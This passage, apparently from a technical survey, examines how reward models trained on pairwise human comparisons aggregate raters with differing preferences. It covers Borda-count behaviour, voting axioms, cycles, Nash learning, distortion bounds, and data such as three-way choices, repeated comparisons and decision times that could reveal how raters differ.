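The error arises because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 1 raises a rater's chance of picking the better response from 50% to 73%, and a gap of 4 raises it to 98%. The minority's preference is four times as strong but shifts the probability of each choice only about twice as far, so the larger number of majority raters outweighs it.

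How much this matters depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. If A and B start out equally likely and β = 1, the policy trained on the reward model picks A 52% of the time, while a policy trained on average utility would pick it 38% of the time. With β = 0.1, the figures are 67% and 0.7%.

### Three responses that no utilities fit

Data from a single pair can't show that the model is wrong, because some reward gap fits any win rate. Adding a third response can expose the error. Suppose the majority also prefers B to C by 1 unit, and the minority prefers C to B by 4. Then A beats B 51.7% of the time and B beats C equally often, so by the product rule A should beat C 53.4% of the time, but it actually wins 61.7% of the time. The group's choices violate the product rule even though each rater's choices satisfy it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany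 and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters.

The model is therefore misspecified even for pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what maximum likelihood converges to in that case. Let w_ab be the share of comparisons that are between a and b, and p_ab the true probability that a wins. The expected loss is a constant plus

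$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} w_{ab}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ab} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r_a - r_b)\big),$$

where D_KL measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. The fitted rewards approach the ones that minimise this weighted sum. If some rewards fit every pair, all the terms can be zero, and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the model has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and it favours the pairs that raters compare most often.

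In the example, with unlimited data, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.07 if raters compare only A with B and B with C, and 0.18 if they compare all three pairs equally often.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated choices among 16 responses, designed so that they knew the best-fitting rewards. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached those values whether or not the model was right. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong.

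Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the rewards are anyone's utilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. For example, a developer might use no raters and take every preferred response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. If one response is made by editing the other, they are no longer independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

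### The fitted order is a Borda count

Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives one equation for each response a:

$$\sum_b w_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b w_{ab}\,p_{ab}.$$

The fitted model thus predicts each response's total number of wins correctly, even if it gets every pair wrong. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the weights cancel. If we also count each response as winning half the time against itself, the predicted average win rate is the same increasing function of r_a for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

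This average win rate is the Borda count, up to rescaling. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry ranks responses by Borda count whenever its input omits something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is. They assume unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a reward function that can take any value for each response.

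If raters always pick the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. A strong preference therefore counts more than a weak one only if it places the response above more of the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grants would benefit greatly from the information, but the reward model learns to favour responses that omit it.

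The fitted order does match the order of average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. The Pell Grant example breaks the same-distribution condition, because opinions on the grant differ far more than opinions on most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order can be wrong even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

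The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater who likes A best and fears that B will win can vote against B in every comparison, even against responses the rater likes less than B.

In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the numbers from 0 to 1 as options. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upward, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so its average was still the number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. The options above 0.8 have the highest average utility, but their Borda counts are between 0.45 and 0.55, the same as for options between 0.35 and 0.45.

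Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main experiment on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained the reward model without labels showing which standard applied, then tested it on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
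|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer is often the more helpful one, and the combined model scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. This result, from real human labels, shows the drawback of mixing two standards in one score, but it doesn't test whether the scores follow the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each response a distribution of utilities. Scoring responses by the lowest 1% of that distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The method assumes that the utilities of two responses vary independently. A rater who cares about safety breaks that assumption by marking down every harmful answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can learn from anonymous pairs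 how much the utility gap between two responses varies among raters.

### Changing the order by changing the sample

If developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from some distribution, the result still holds, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. The order can then depend on that distribution, as Shirali and colleagues show in an example with two equally common types of rater.

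| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose responses 1 and 2 appear equally often. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, response 2 gets a higher reward than response 1, but at 4% the order reverses. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the sample covers every pair.

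Noisier raters can improve the reward model's ranking. When all three responses are equally common, the model ranks response 1 above response 2. Halving every utility gap in the choice formula makes the raters noisier and reverses this order, because smaller gaps lie on the straighter part of the logistic curve, where choice probabilities change more nearly in proportion to the gap.

A single reward model can also give the highest reward to a response that no rater strongly prefers. Suppose one third of raters want long summaries, one third want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium-length ones. In Shirali and colleagues' example, the average utility is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either. Its fitted reward is only 0.013 higher than theirs, so with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy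 would barely change. The harm here is mostly that the policy doesn't shift toward the long and short summaries, which have higher average utility.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling changes the order for real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated utilities for groups such as Republicans and Democrats by treating survey answers as choices that follow Luce's formula, and then calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. The order could change for 306 questions (20%) and was stable for the rest. The top answer could change for 136 (9%). For half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. Survey answers are not ratings of text, and the analysis treats each group as a single type of rater, but the result shows that the problem also occurs with utilities estimated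 from real opinions.

### Why anonymous pairs don't reveal average utility

A better estimator could not fix the 70/30 example. If everyone in a second population preferred A to B by 0.07 in utility, A would win 51.7% of comparisons there too, and a dataset with one anonymous choice per rater would look exactly the same. But B has the higher average utility in the first population and A has it in the second, so no method can use such data to rank A and B correctly by average utility in both.

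Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility of this kind for raters who never make errors. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of rater. Their result rules out learning even which response has the higher average.

More responses can help in special cases. Fang and colleagues report that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five items and data on every pair. "Generically" means that exceptions exist but form a negligible share of all possible utilities. Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. With five items, each group's utilities have four free gaps, and the size of the first group brings the total to nine unknowns. There are ten win rates. With four items, there are seven unknowns and only six win rates. But a developer would need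 to know that there are exactly two types of rater and have precise win rates for all ten pairs. Most preference datasets have one judgement per pair. Several choices from the same rater carry much more information about how raters differ.

The choice of average utility as the target is also debatable. Shirali and colleagues argue that, under weak conditions, choices can determine how a target ranks options only if the target is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group fails this test because adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices but can change which group is worst off. Among weighted sums, they choose the plain average because unequal weights would need special justification.

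But even a plain average compares utilities between people, and the Bradley-Terry model measures each person's utility in units of that person's error. The 30% who prefer B by 4 units might care a lot about the difference, or they might be careful readers who rarely misjudge it. If they are only more careful, it would be a mistake to choose B because of their larger gap.

### Which voting axioms does the fit satisfy?

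Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which avoids comparing different people's utilities. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply this approach to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting with linear rewards can violate both axioms, even when every rater ranks all the responses.

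The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, so the first failure comes from restricting the reward to a linear function of features. A smaller version of their counterexample has three raters and four responses. Two raters have feature weights (1, 1) and the third has (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Utility for two raters | Utility for one rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
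| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.011) | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three raters prefer D to C, but D has the lower reward. The fitted weights, 0.33 and 0.21, mostly reflect the comparisons with A and B, where the features differ a lot and the raters disagree. The features of C and D are so similar that correcting their order would take a large change in the weights, which would make the other predictions worse.

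The error in the reward is only 0.001, so it would hardly affect a policy. Ge and colleagues' counterexample also depends on nearly identical responses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, their theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, so changing the loss function within that class wouldn't help.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. For linear rewards, they show that Pareto optimality does hold in an idealised dataset where feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail there.

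Their "voters" are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of people. This makes Pareto optimality more relevant, because a few principles will often rank a pair the same way, while a large group of people rarely will.

Another option is to replace the loss with explicit constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses a linear program that requires the reward to rank a pair as the raters do when they all agree and, where possible, as the majority does when they don't. Any solution to the program satisfies both axioms. Using this method requires knowing how the whole group would vote on each pair, which can't be determined from one judgement per pair.

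### A majority of one

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that the failures of majority consistency mostly disappear in practice. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses and that the reward model can assign any value to each response. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is its number of wins. If one response beats all the others, it has the most wins and gets the highest reward. If all the labels fit one ranking, the rewards follow that ranking, as long as a penalty keeps them finite.

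The theorem is correct, but only one person judged each pair, so that person's choice counts as the "majority". In the example with A, B and C, most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. If different raters judge the two pairs, A wins both only 32% of the time (0.517 × 0.617). In the other 68% of datasets, the reward model can satisfy the axiom without putting A, the population's favourite, first. The result shows that the model follows its labels consistently, but it gives little reason to think that the labels represent the raters.

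Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several judgements per pair and training only on the majority's choice. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. If every rater provides a complete ranking and the reward is unrestricted, this method satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, so the sizes of the fitted rewards, which matter under a KL penalty, no longer reflect how strongly the group prefers one response over another.

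### Cycles

Sometimes there is no majority ranking. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If all pairs are equally common, a reward model can do no better than give all three responses the same reward.

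Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the network's internal representation of a response. They split the excess loss (the loss above a perfect predictor's) into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the representation fails to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation distinguishes but no single score can fit.

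In the cycle above, a representation that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, so the excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is entirely agreement cost. If the representation treats A and C as the same response, the merged response wins half its comparisons with B. Equal rewards then fit all the win rates that the representation can distinguish, and the same 0.057 becomes embedding loss.

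Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation gets finer, their upper bound on the embedding loss never rises and their lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. They conclude that an intermediate level of detail can be best. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

The two parts do behave this way in the example, but a finer representation never raises the lowest loss a reward model could achieve, because the model can always ignore the extra detail. If the measured loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or the limit their theorem places on the reward gaps. The extra detail can't remove a cycle, and it doesn't create the disagreement.

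### Replacing the reward with a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2024, needs no score for each response. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi_1 \text{ beats } \pi_2),$$

where both policies must stay within a set KL distance of the starting model. Without that limit, the solution is the von Neumann winner from the section on regret. Voting theorists know the same solution as maximal lotteries, a rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. In Condorcet's example it picks each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, it always picks that response.

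*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares Nash learning with RLHF by how much average utility each can lose. In its model, each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The sharpness s is the same for everyone, so differences in how carefully raters choose can't be mistaken for differences in utility. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over all populations.

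No method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

if each rater makes one comparison and the number of responses is large. The proof hides one good response among many others. Take s = 4.6, so that a rater picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Let 19% of raters give the special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, and let 81% give it 0 and all others 0.1. Every pair then splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special response. Yet its average utility is 0.19, and that of the others is 0.08.

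Nash learning matches this limit, and the argument takes two steps. The learned policy wins at least half its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, U*. Two straight lines, one with the logistic curve's slope at zero and one joining its values at gaps of 0 and 1, then turn the win rate into a bound on utility:

$$\tfrac12 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{Nash}} \text{ beats } \pi^*) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}\, U_{\text{Nash}} - \big(\sigma(s) - \tfrac12\big)\, U^*.$$

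Rearranging gives the bound above. For RLHF without a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues use the Borda count and need to apply this step twice, so their upper bound is the square of the one above.

| Sharpness s | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
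| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because only their errors show which preferences are weak.

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' three-response proof, with s = 5, shows how. Let 97% of raters have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, and let 3% have 0, 1 and 0. If raters compared A with B, A would win 71% of the time. But suppose 99% of the responses they see are C. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. A does so 3.2% of the time and B 3.6%, so B gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never writes C, the KL limit restricts the policy to A and B, and it produces B. Its average utility is then 0.03, whereas A would give 0.19.

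This example requires a dataset full of responses that the starting model almost never writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and it is an open problem whether RLHF can do as badly in that case. The distortion can be unbounded if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often, also draws its pairs dependently.

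### What Nash learning gives up

Nash learning handles the last example correctly because it uses the direct comparison between A and B. But only one in 20,000 pairs in that dataset compares the two. Because Nash learning can't pool evidence through a utility, it would need a huge number of choices to learn how they compare.

Developers also lose a score they can use for tasks such as filtering training data or picking the best of many samples. When preferences form a cycle, the policy has to randomise, so two users who ask the same question may get answers that most raters would not consider equally good.

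Nash learning doesn't recover the strength of preferences either. In the 70/30 example, A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so without a KL limit the policy always answers A. On Gölz and colleagues' scale, with s = 4 and each rater's less preferred response at zero, A has an average utility of 0.175 and B has 0.3. The policy therefore chooses the response with the lower average utility, even though the ratio of 1.7 is within the guaranteed bound of 2.1.

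Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee applies only to the average over the whole population, not to groups of users within it. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. A method that could serve different coffees to different known groups reduced this to 1.08.

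## Which extra data would reveal how raters differ?

As the previous section showed, the two populations in the table below look the same if each rater makes one anonymous choice between A and B. Other kinds of data would tell them apart. The figures assume that every rater follows Luce's formula exactly, and the last row also needs a model of decision times.

| | 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 4 | Everyone prefers A by 0.07 |
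|---|---|---|
| Raters who pick A over B | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Raters who pick B when a copy of A is also on offer | 40% | 32% |
| Chance that a rater gives the same answer twice | 71% | 50% |
| Decision time of those who pick B, compared with those who pick A | 29% shorter | the same |

### Choices among three responses

In the first population, raters who like A also like its copy, so the two utilities are correlated across raters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines what data would reveal such correlations. It uses the correlated probit, a random utility model with jointly normal utilities that extends Thurstone's model by allowing correlated errors.

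They prove that pairwise choices can't determine the correlations, however many a developer collects. The easiest case is the one where all responses have the same average utility. Every pair then splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are two similar responses, B is a different one, and B's utility is uncorrelated with theirs. If all three also have equal variances, B gets the following share of the choices from the full set, where ρ is the correlation between A₁ and A₂:

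$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi} \arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

This is 33% when ρ = 0, 38% when ρ = 0.5 and 45% when ρ = 0.9. It reaches 50% when ρ = 1, which is the red bus and blue bus result.

When the average utilities differ, pairwise choices are still not enough to determine how raters differ, because there are more unknowns than pairs. Three responses have two gaps in average utility, plus two variances and one covariance of those gaps. The scale is arbitrary, which removes one unknown and leaves four, but there are only three pairs. With n responses, there are always n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

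Choices from the full set of three supply the missing information. The chance of the ranking A, B, C equals the chance that B beats C minus the chance that B is the best of the three. Winners from pairs and triples together therefore give the probabilities of all six rankings. (For three responses, winners from the triple alone would not be enough, because they give only two free numbers.)

The proof that these six probabilities determine everything is geometric. Only differences in utility matter, so each rater's three utilities can be plotted as a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of responses, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The raters form a bell-shaped cloud of points. A pair's win rate gives the distance from the cloud's centre to that pair's line, measured in widths of the cloud, and the share of raters in each wedge then gives the cloud's shape.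 With more than three responses, triples that share a pair can be put on a common scale.

To estimate every average and covariance to within ε, the algorithm of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues needs a number of three-way rankings of order

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\, \gamma^{24}},$$

up to logarithms, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. The n²/ε² is unavoidable, because they also prove that each pair must appear together in about 1/ε² rankings. The 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF form 51 billion pairs, so a reward model would have to predict correlations from features instead of estimating each one.

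The lower bound contains no γ, so the power of 24 may come mostly from the method of proof. Taken literally, that power makes the guarantee useless for near-duplicates, where correlation matters most. If A₁ and A₂ have a correlation of 0.9, few raters place B between them, so γ falls from 1/6 to about 0.05 and the upper bound grows by a factor of nearly 3 trillion.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model could use a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others the person would prefer. The plain logit model can't use the ranking, because it assigns everyone the same utilities. On simulated data with equal average utilities and covariances of plus or minus one, the logit and the correlated model trained on pairs were both right 50% of the time, while the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices reached 79%. In one design where the averages also differed,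 the correlated model reached 95% with either kind of training data, compared with 79% for the logit.

On real data, the correlated model did almost no better than the plain logit. Across 16 tests with sushi rankings, film ratings and joke ratings, the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices tied with the logit in 14, lost by one percentage point in one and won by two points in one. The win came on the only dataset in which everybody had ranked every item. When trained on pairs, the correlated model did worse than the logit in all 16 tests. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gain to large differences in the items' average popularity, which the logit already captures.

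Correlations can still matter when a developer shows users several answers. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. Under the correlated model, it was sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin is divisive and tends to suit people who don't like tuna, so more people found a favourite on that menu.

### From correlations to a distribution of tastes

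Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the linear rewards of the earlier sections but give each rater a separate weight vector θ, with each rater following Luce's formula within a choice set. They ask whether anonymous choices determine the distribution of θ across raters.

One pairwise choice per rater doesn't reveal how raters differ. If half the raters have weights θ and the other half have −θ, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if no rater cared about any feature. Choices among three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose two responses have a feature equal to 1, a third has it equal to 0, and half the raters put a weight of 3 on the feature while the other half put −3. When all three are offered together, the third response gets 47% of the choices, compared with 33% if nobody cared about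 the feature.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and co-authors proved in 2012. One choice per rater from sets of at least three options determines the whole distribution of θ, under these conditions:

- The distribution doesn't have very heavy tails.
- The features vary freely over some region around zero.
- Raters' tastes are independent of the responses they see.

The second condition is hard to meet with text, because a finite collection of answers can only approximate a continuous region of features. The third condition does not hold for a product where users write their own prompts, because people with different tastes then see different responses. The theorem also assumes unlimited raters and gives no estimate of how many a developer would need.

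The theorem also can't reveal lasting tastes that look like random errors, such as the fixed Plackett-Luce rankings in the first section. Someone applying it to people with those rankings would conclude that they all share one utility and choose with some randomness.

Many pairs from one rater can also identify that rater's θ, as long as the feature differences span every direction. With 4,096 features, this requires at least 4,096 varied pairs per rater. It also requires the exact win probability for each pair, and a single choice gives only a noisy estimate of that probability.

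### Sorting raters into groups

To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues assume there are a few types of rater and train one policy for each type. Their method, EM-DPO, adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data from a mixture of sources.

1. For each rater and each type, multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the probability that its current policy gives to all of that rater's choices. Rescale the results so that they sum to one for each rater.

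2. Set each type's share to the average of these weights. Then retrain each type's policy with DPO, counting every choice in proportion to its rater's weight for that type.

In the 70/30 population, a rater who picks B once has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority. The chance rises to 95% for a rater who picks the minority's favourite in three comparable pairs.

A developer who doesn't know a new user's type needs one policy for everybody. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret of any type, where a type's regret is the utility it loses compared with its own best policy. Adding a constant to all of one type's utilities doesn't change its regret, but doubling them doubles it, so the method still depends on comparing the sizes of different types' utility gaps.

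The tests of EM-DPO used only simulated raters. In the test built for the opposite-tastes problem, three personalities chose among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of them had exactly opposite tastes, and each rater made one choice. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
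|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with the true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

A third option helped with the two opposed personalities but closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary DPO and training with known types. It also slightly lowered accuracy for the third personality.

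The other test simulated raters from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 pairwise choices each. EM-DPO was 3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and 1 point more accurate for Pakistan, but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its combined policy's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

### How many groups can rankings separate?

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider k groups of raters, each with its own Plackett-Luce model. Adapting a 2016 result by Zhao and co-authors, they show that rankings of m responses can't always separate the groups when m is at most 2k − 1. Separating two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and separating five requires at least ten. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses could separate two to four groups, depending on how many responses were ranked.

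Their example has two equal groups, one that ranks four responses A, B, C, D and one that ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second case, two equal groups rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. People who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first case, but D to C in the second. Rankings of three responses can't show this link because each leaves out one of the four, so they produce identical data in both cases. A full ranking of four would reveal the link, as would two comparisons by the same rater, A with B and C with D.

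This limit does not contradict the theorem that three options are enough, because it applies when each response has its own free utility and raters rank one fixed set. In the theorem, the same weights apply to many sets with different features, so choices on one prompt help to interpret choices on another. The limit also shows only that some mixtures are impossible to tell apart, not that all of them are.

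Li and colleagues try to get around the limit without asking raters for more data. They generate extra responses with the base model and place them below all the responses that raters ranked. In a check with trained ranking models, 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones. They also prove that longer partial rankings can make the groups identifiable, but the theorem assumes that any of the responses, including the generated ones, could have taken the top places. Their method always places the generated responses last, so those ranks contain no information about how raters differ.

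Their method, MoPLEx, nevertheless recovered known groups much better than earlier methods did. With four groups, each defined by a scoring criterion such as helpfulness or honesty, it assigned 71% of test rankings to the right group, compared with about 27% for three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, including EM-DPO. It predicted 75.0% of pairs correctly. This fell to 70.7% without the generated responses and to 65.5% with a single group, so the mixture contributed more than the extra responses did. Neither this test nor a second one, which used 12 demographic profiles, shows whether real raters fall into a few clear groups.

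### Asking the same rater again

Asking a rater the same question repeatedly gives direct evidence of how strongly that rater prefers one option to another. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by average utility.

One of their estimators gives a rater who picks A in w out of d comparisons the score H_w − H_{d−w}, where H_w = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and H₀ = 0. It then averages the scores over raters. The method works because the utility gap of a rater who picks A with probability p is

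$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k},$$

and the expected score equals the first d terms of this sum. In the 70/30 population, A's true average lead is −0.50, because B is better on average. With unlimited raters, the estimator gives the following results.

| Comparisons per rater | Estimated average lead of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
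| 20 | −0.27 |

B is ahead from the fifth comparison onward. Aiyer and Shao prove that, for a fixed limit on the size of raters' gaps, the number of repeats needs to grow only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. A more obvious method, which estimates each rater's gap by maximum likelihood and caps it at that limit, can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Capping pulls strong preferences toward zero, and averaging over more raters doesn't remove that bias.

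Any method needs at least on the order of log(1/Δ) comparisons per rater. The probability of any sequence of d answers from a rater is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, but the utility gap is not a polynomial in p. Two populations can therefore produce identical data from d comparisons per rater and still have opposite average preferences. Previous impossibility results for one comparison per rater are the case d = 1.

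Most raters don't need to answer that many times. In another of Aiyer and Shao's methods, the number of comparisons per rater is random and usually small, and the rare longer sequences get extra weight to compensate. In a simulation with strong disagreement, the average was between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater.

All these results assume that every rater has the same known error size and that each repeat is an independent choice. If raters remember and repeat their first answer, five comparisons give a score of 2.28 or −2.28, and A comes out ahead again, by 0.08. To prevent this, a developer would have to space the repeats out or disguise them. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each even before any question was repeated.

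### Timing the decision

A website can time each choice without asking the rater anything more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can reveal the average utility gap even if every rater is anonymous and chooses only once.

They use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain choices and decision times together. While comparing A with B, a person accumulates noisy evidence that drifts toward the better option at a speed v, the utility gap. The person decides when the evidence reaches b in favour of A or −b in favour of B. The chance of picking A and the average decision time are then

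$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b \tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and strong preferences lead to fast decisions. With b = ½, the average decision time, in arbitrary units, is 0.25 when the gap is close to zero, 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 0.12 for a gap of 4. This is why raters who pick B in the 70/30 population decide faster on average.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each decision time t. Adding the weights of votes for A, subtracting those of votes for B and dividing by the number of votes gives an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap. For quick decisions, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, so a vote that takes half as long counts more than twice as much. For very slow decisions, the weight approaches zero. They estimate b from the fastest decisions, and extend the method to linear rewards by regressing the weighted votes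 on the feature differences. With unlimited data, the method finds the response with the highest average utility. The limits on distortion in the previous section therefore apply only to methods that use choices alone.

The main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary, b. A person with a higher boundary is more cautious, so they wait for more evidence and make fewer mistakes. If boundaries differ, the estimate of b converges to the lowest one in the population, that of the hastiest raters. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as raters on different tasks or interfaces, but this doesn't help with differences within a group.

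Reading time is a more serious obstacle when the options are text. The basic method treats the whole response time as time spent weighing the options, and its estimate of b grows without limit if everyone also spends a fixed time reading. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave random delays to future work. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 300 words take two and a half minutes to read, and someone who reads 10% more slowly takes about 15 seconds longer. Those 15 seconds could easily exceed the differences in decision time that the method needs to measure.

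Their test on real choices avoided this problem because the options were very short. In each question, 98 people chose between 10 dollars later and a smaller amount today. The researchers first estimated each person's tastes from all of that person's choices and averaged the estimates across people. They then tried to recover that average from 5,000 anonymous choices. They could compare only the direction of the estimated weights. The ordinary Bradley-Terry estimate was about 6.5 degrees off, and the estimate that used response times was about 3.6 degrees off.

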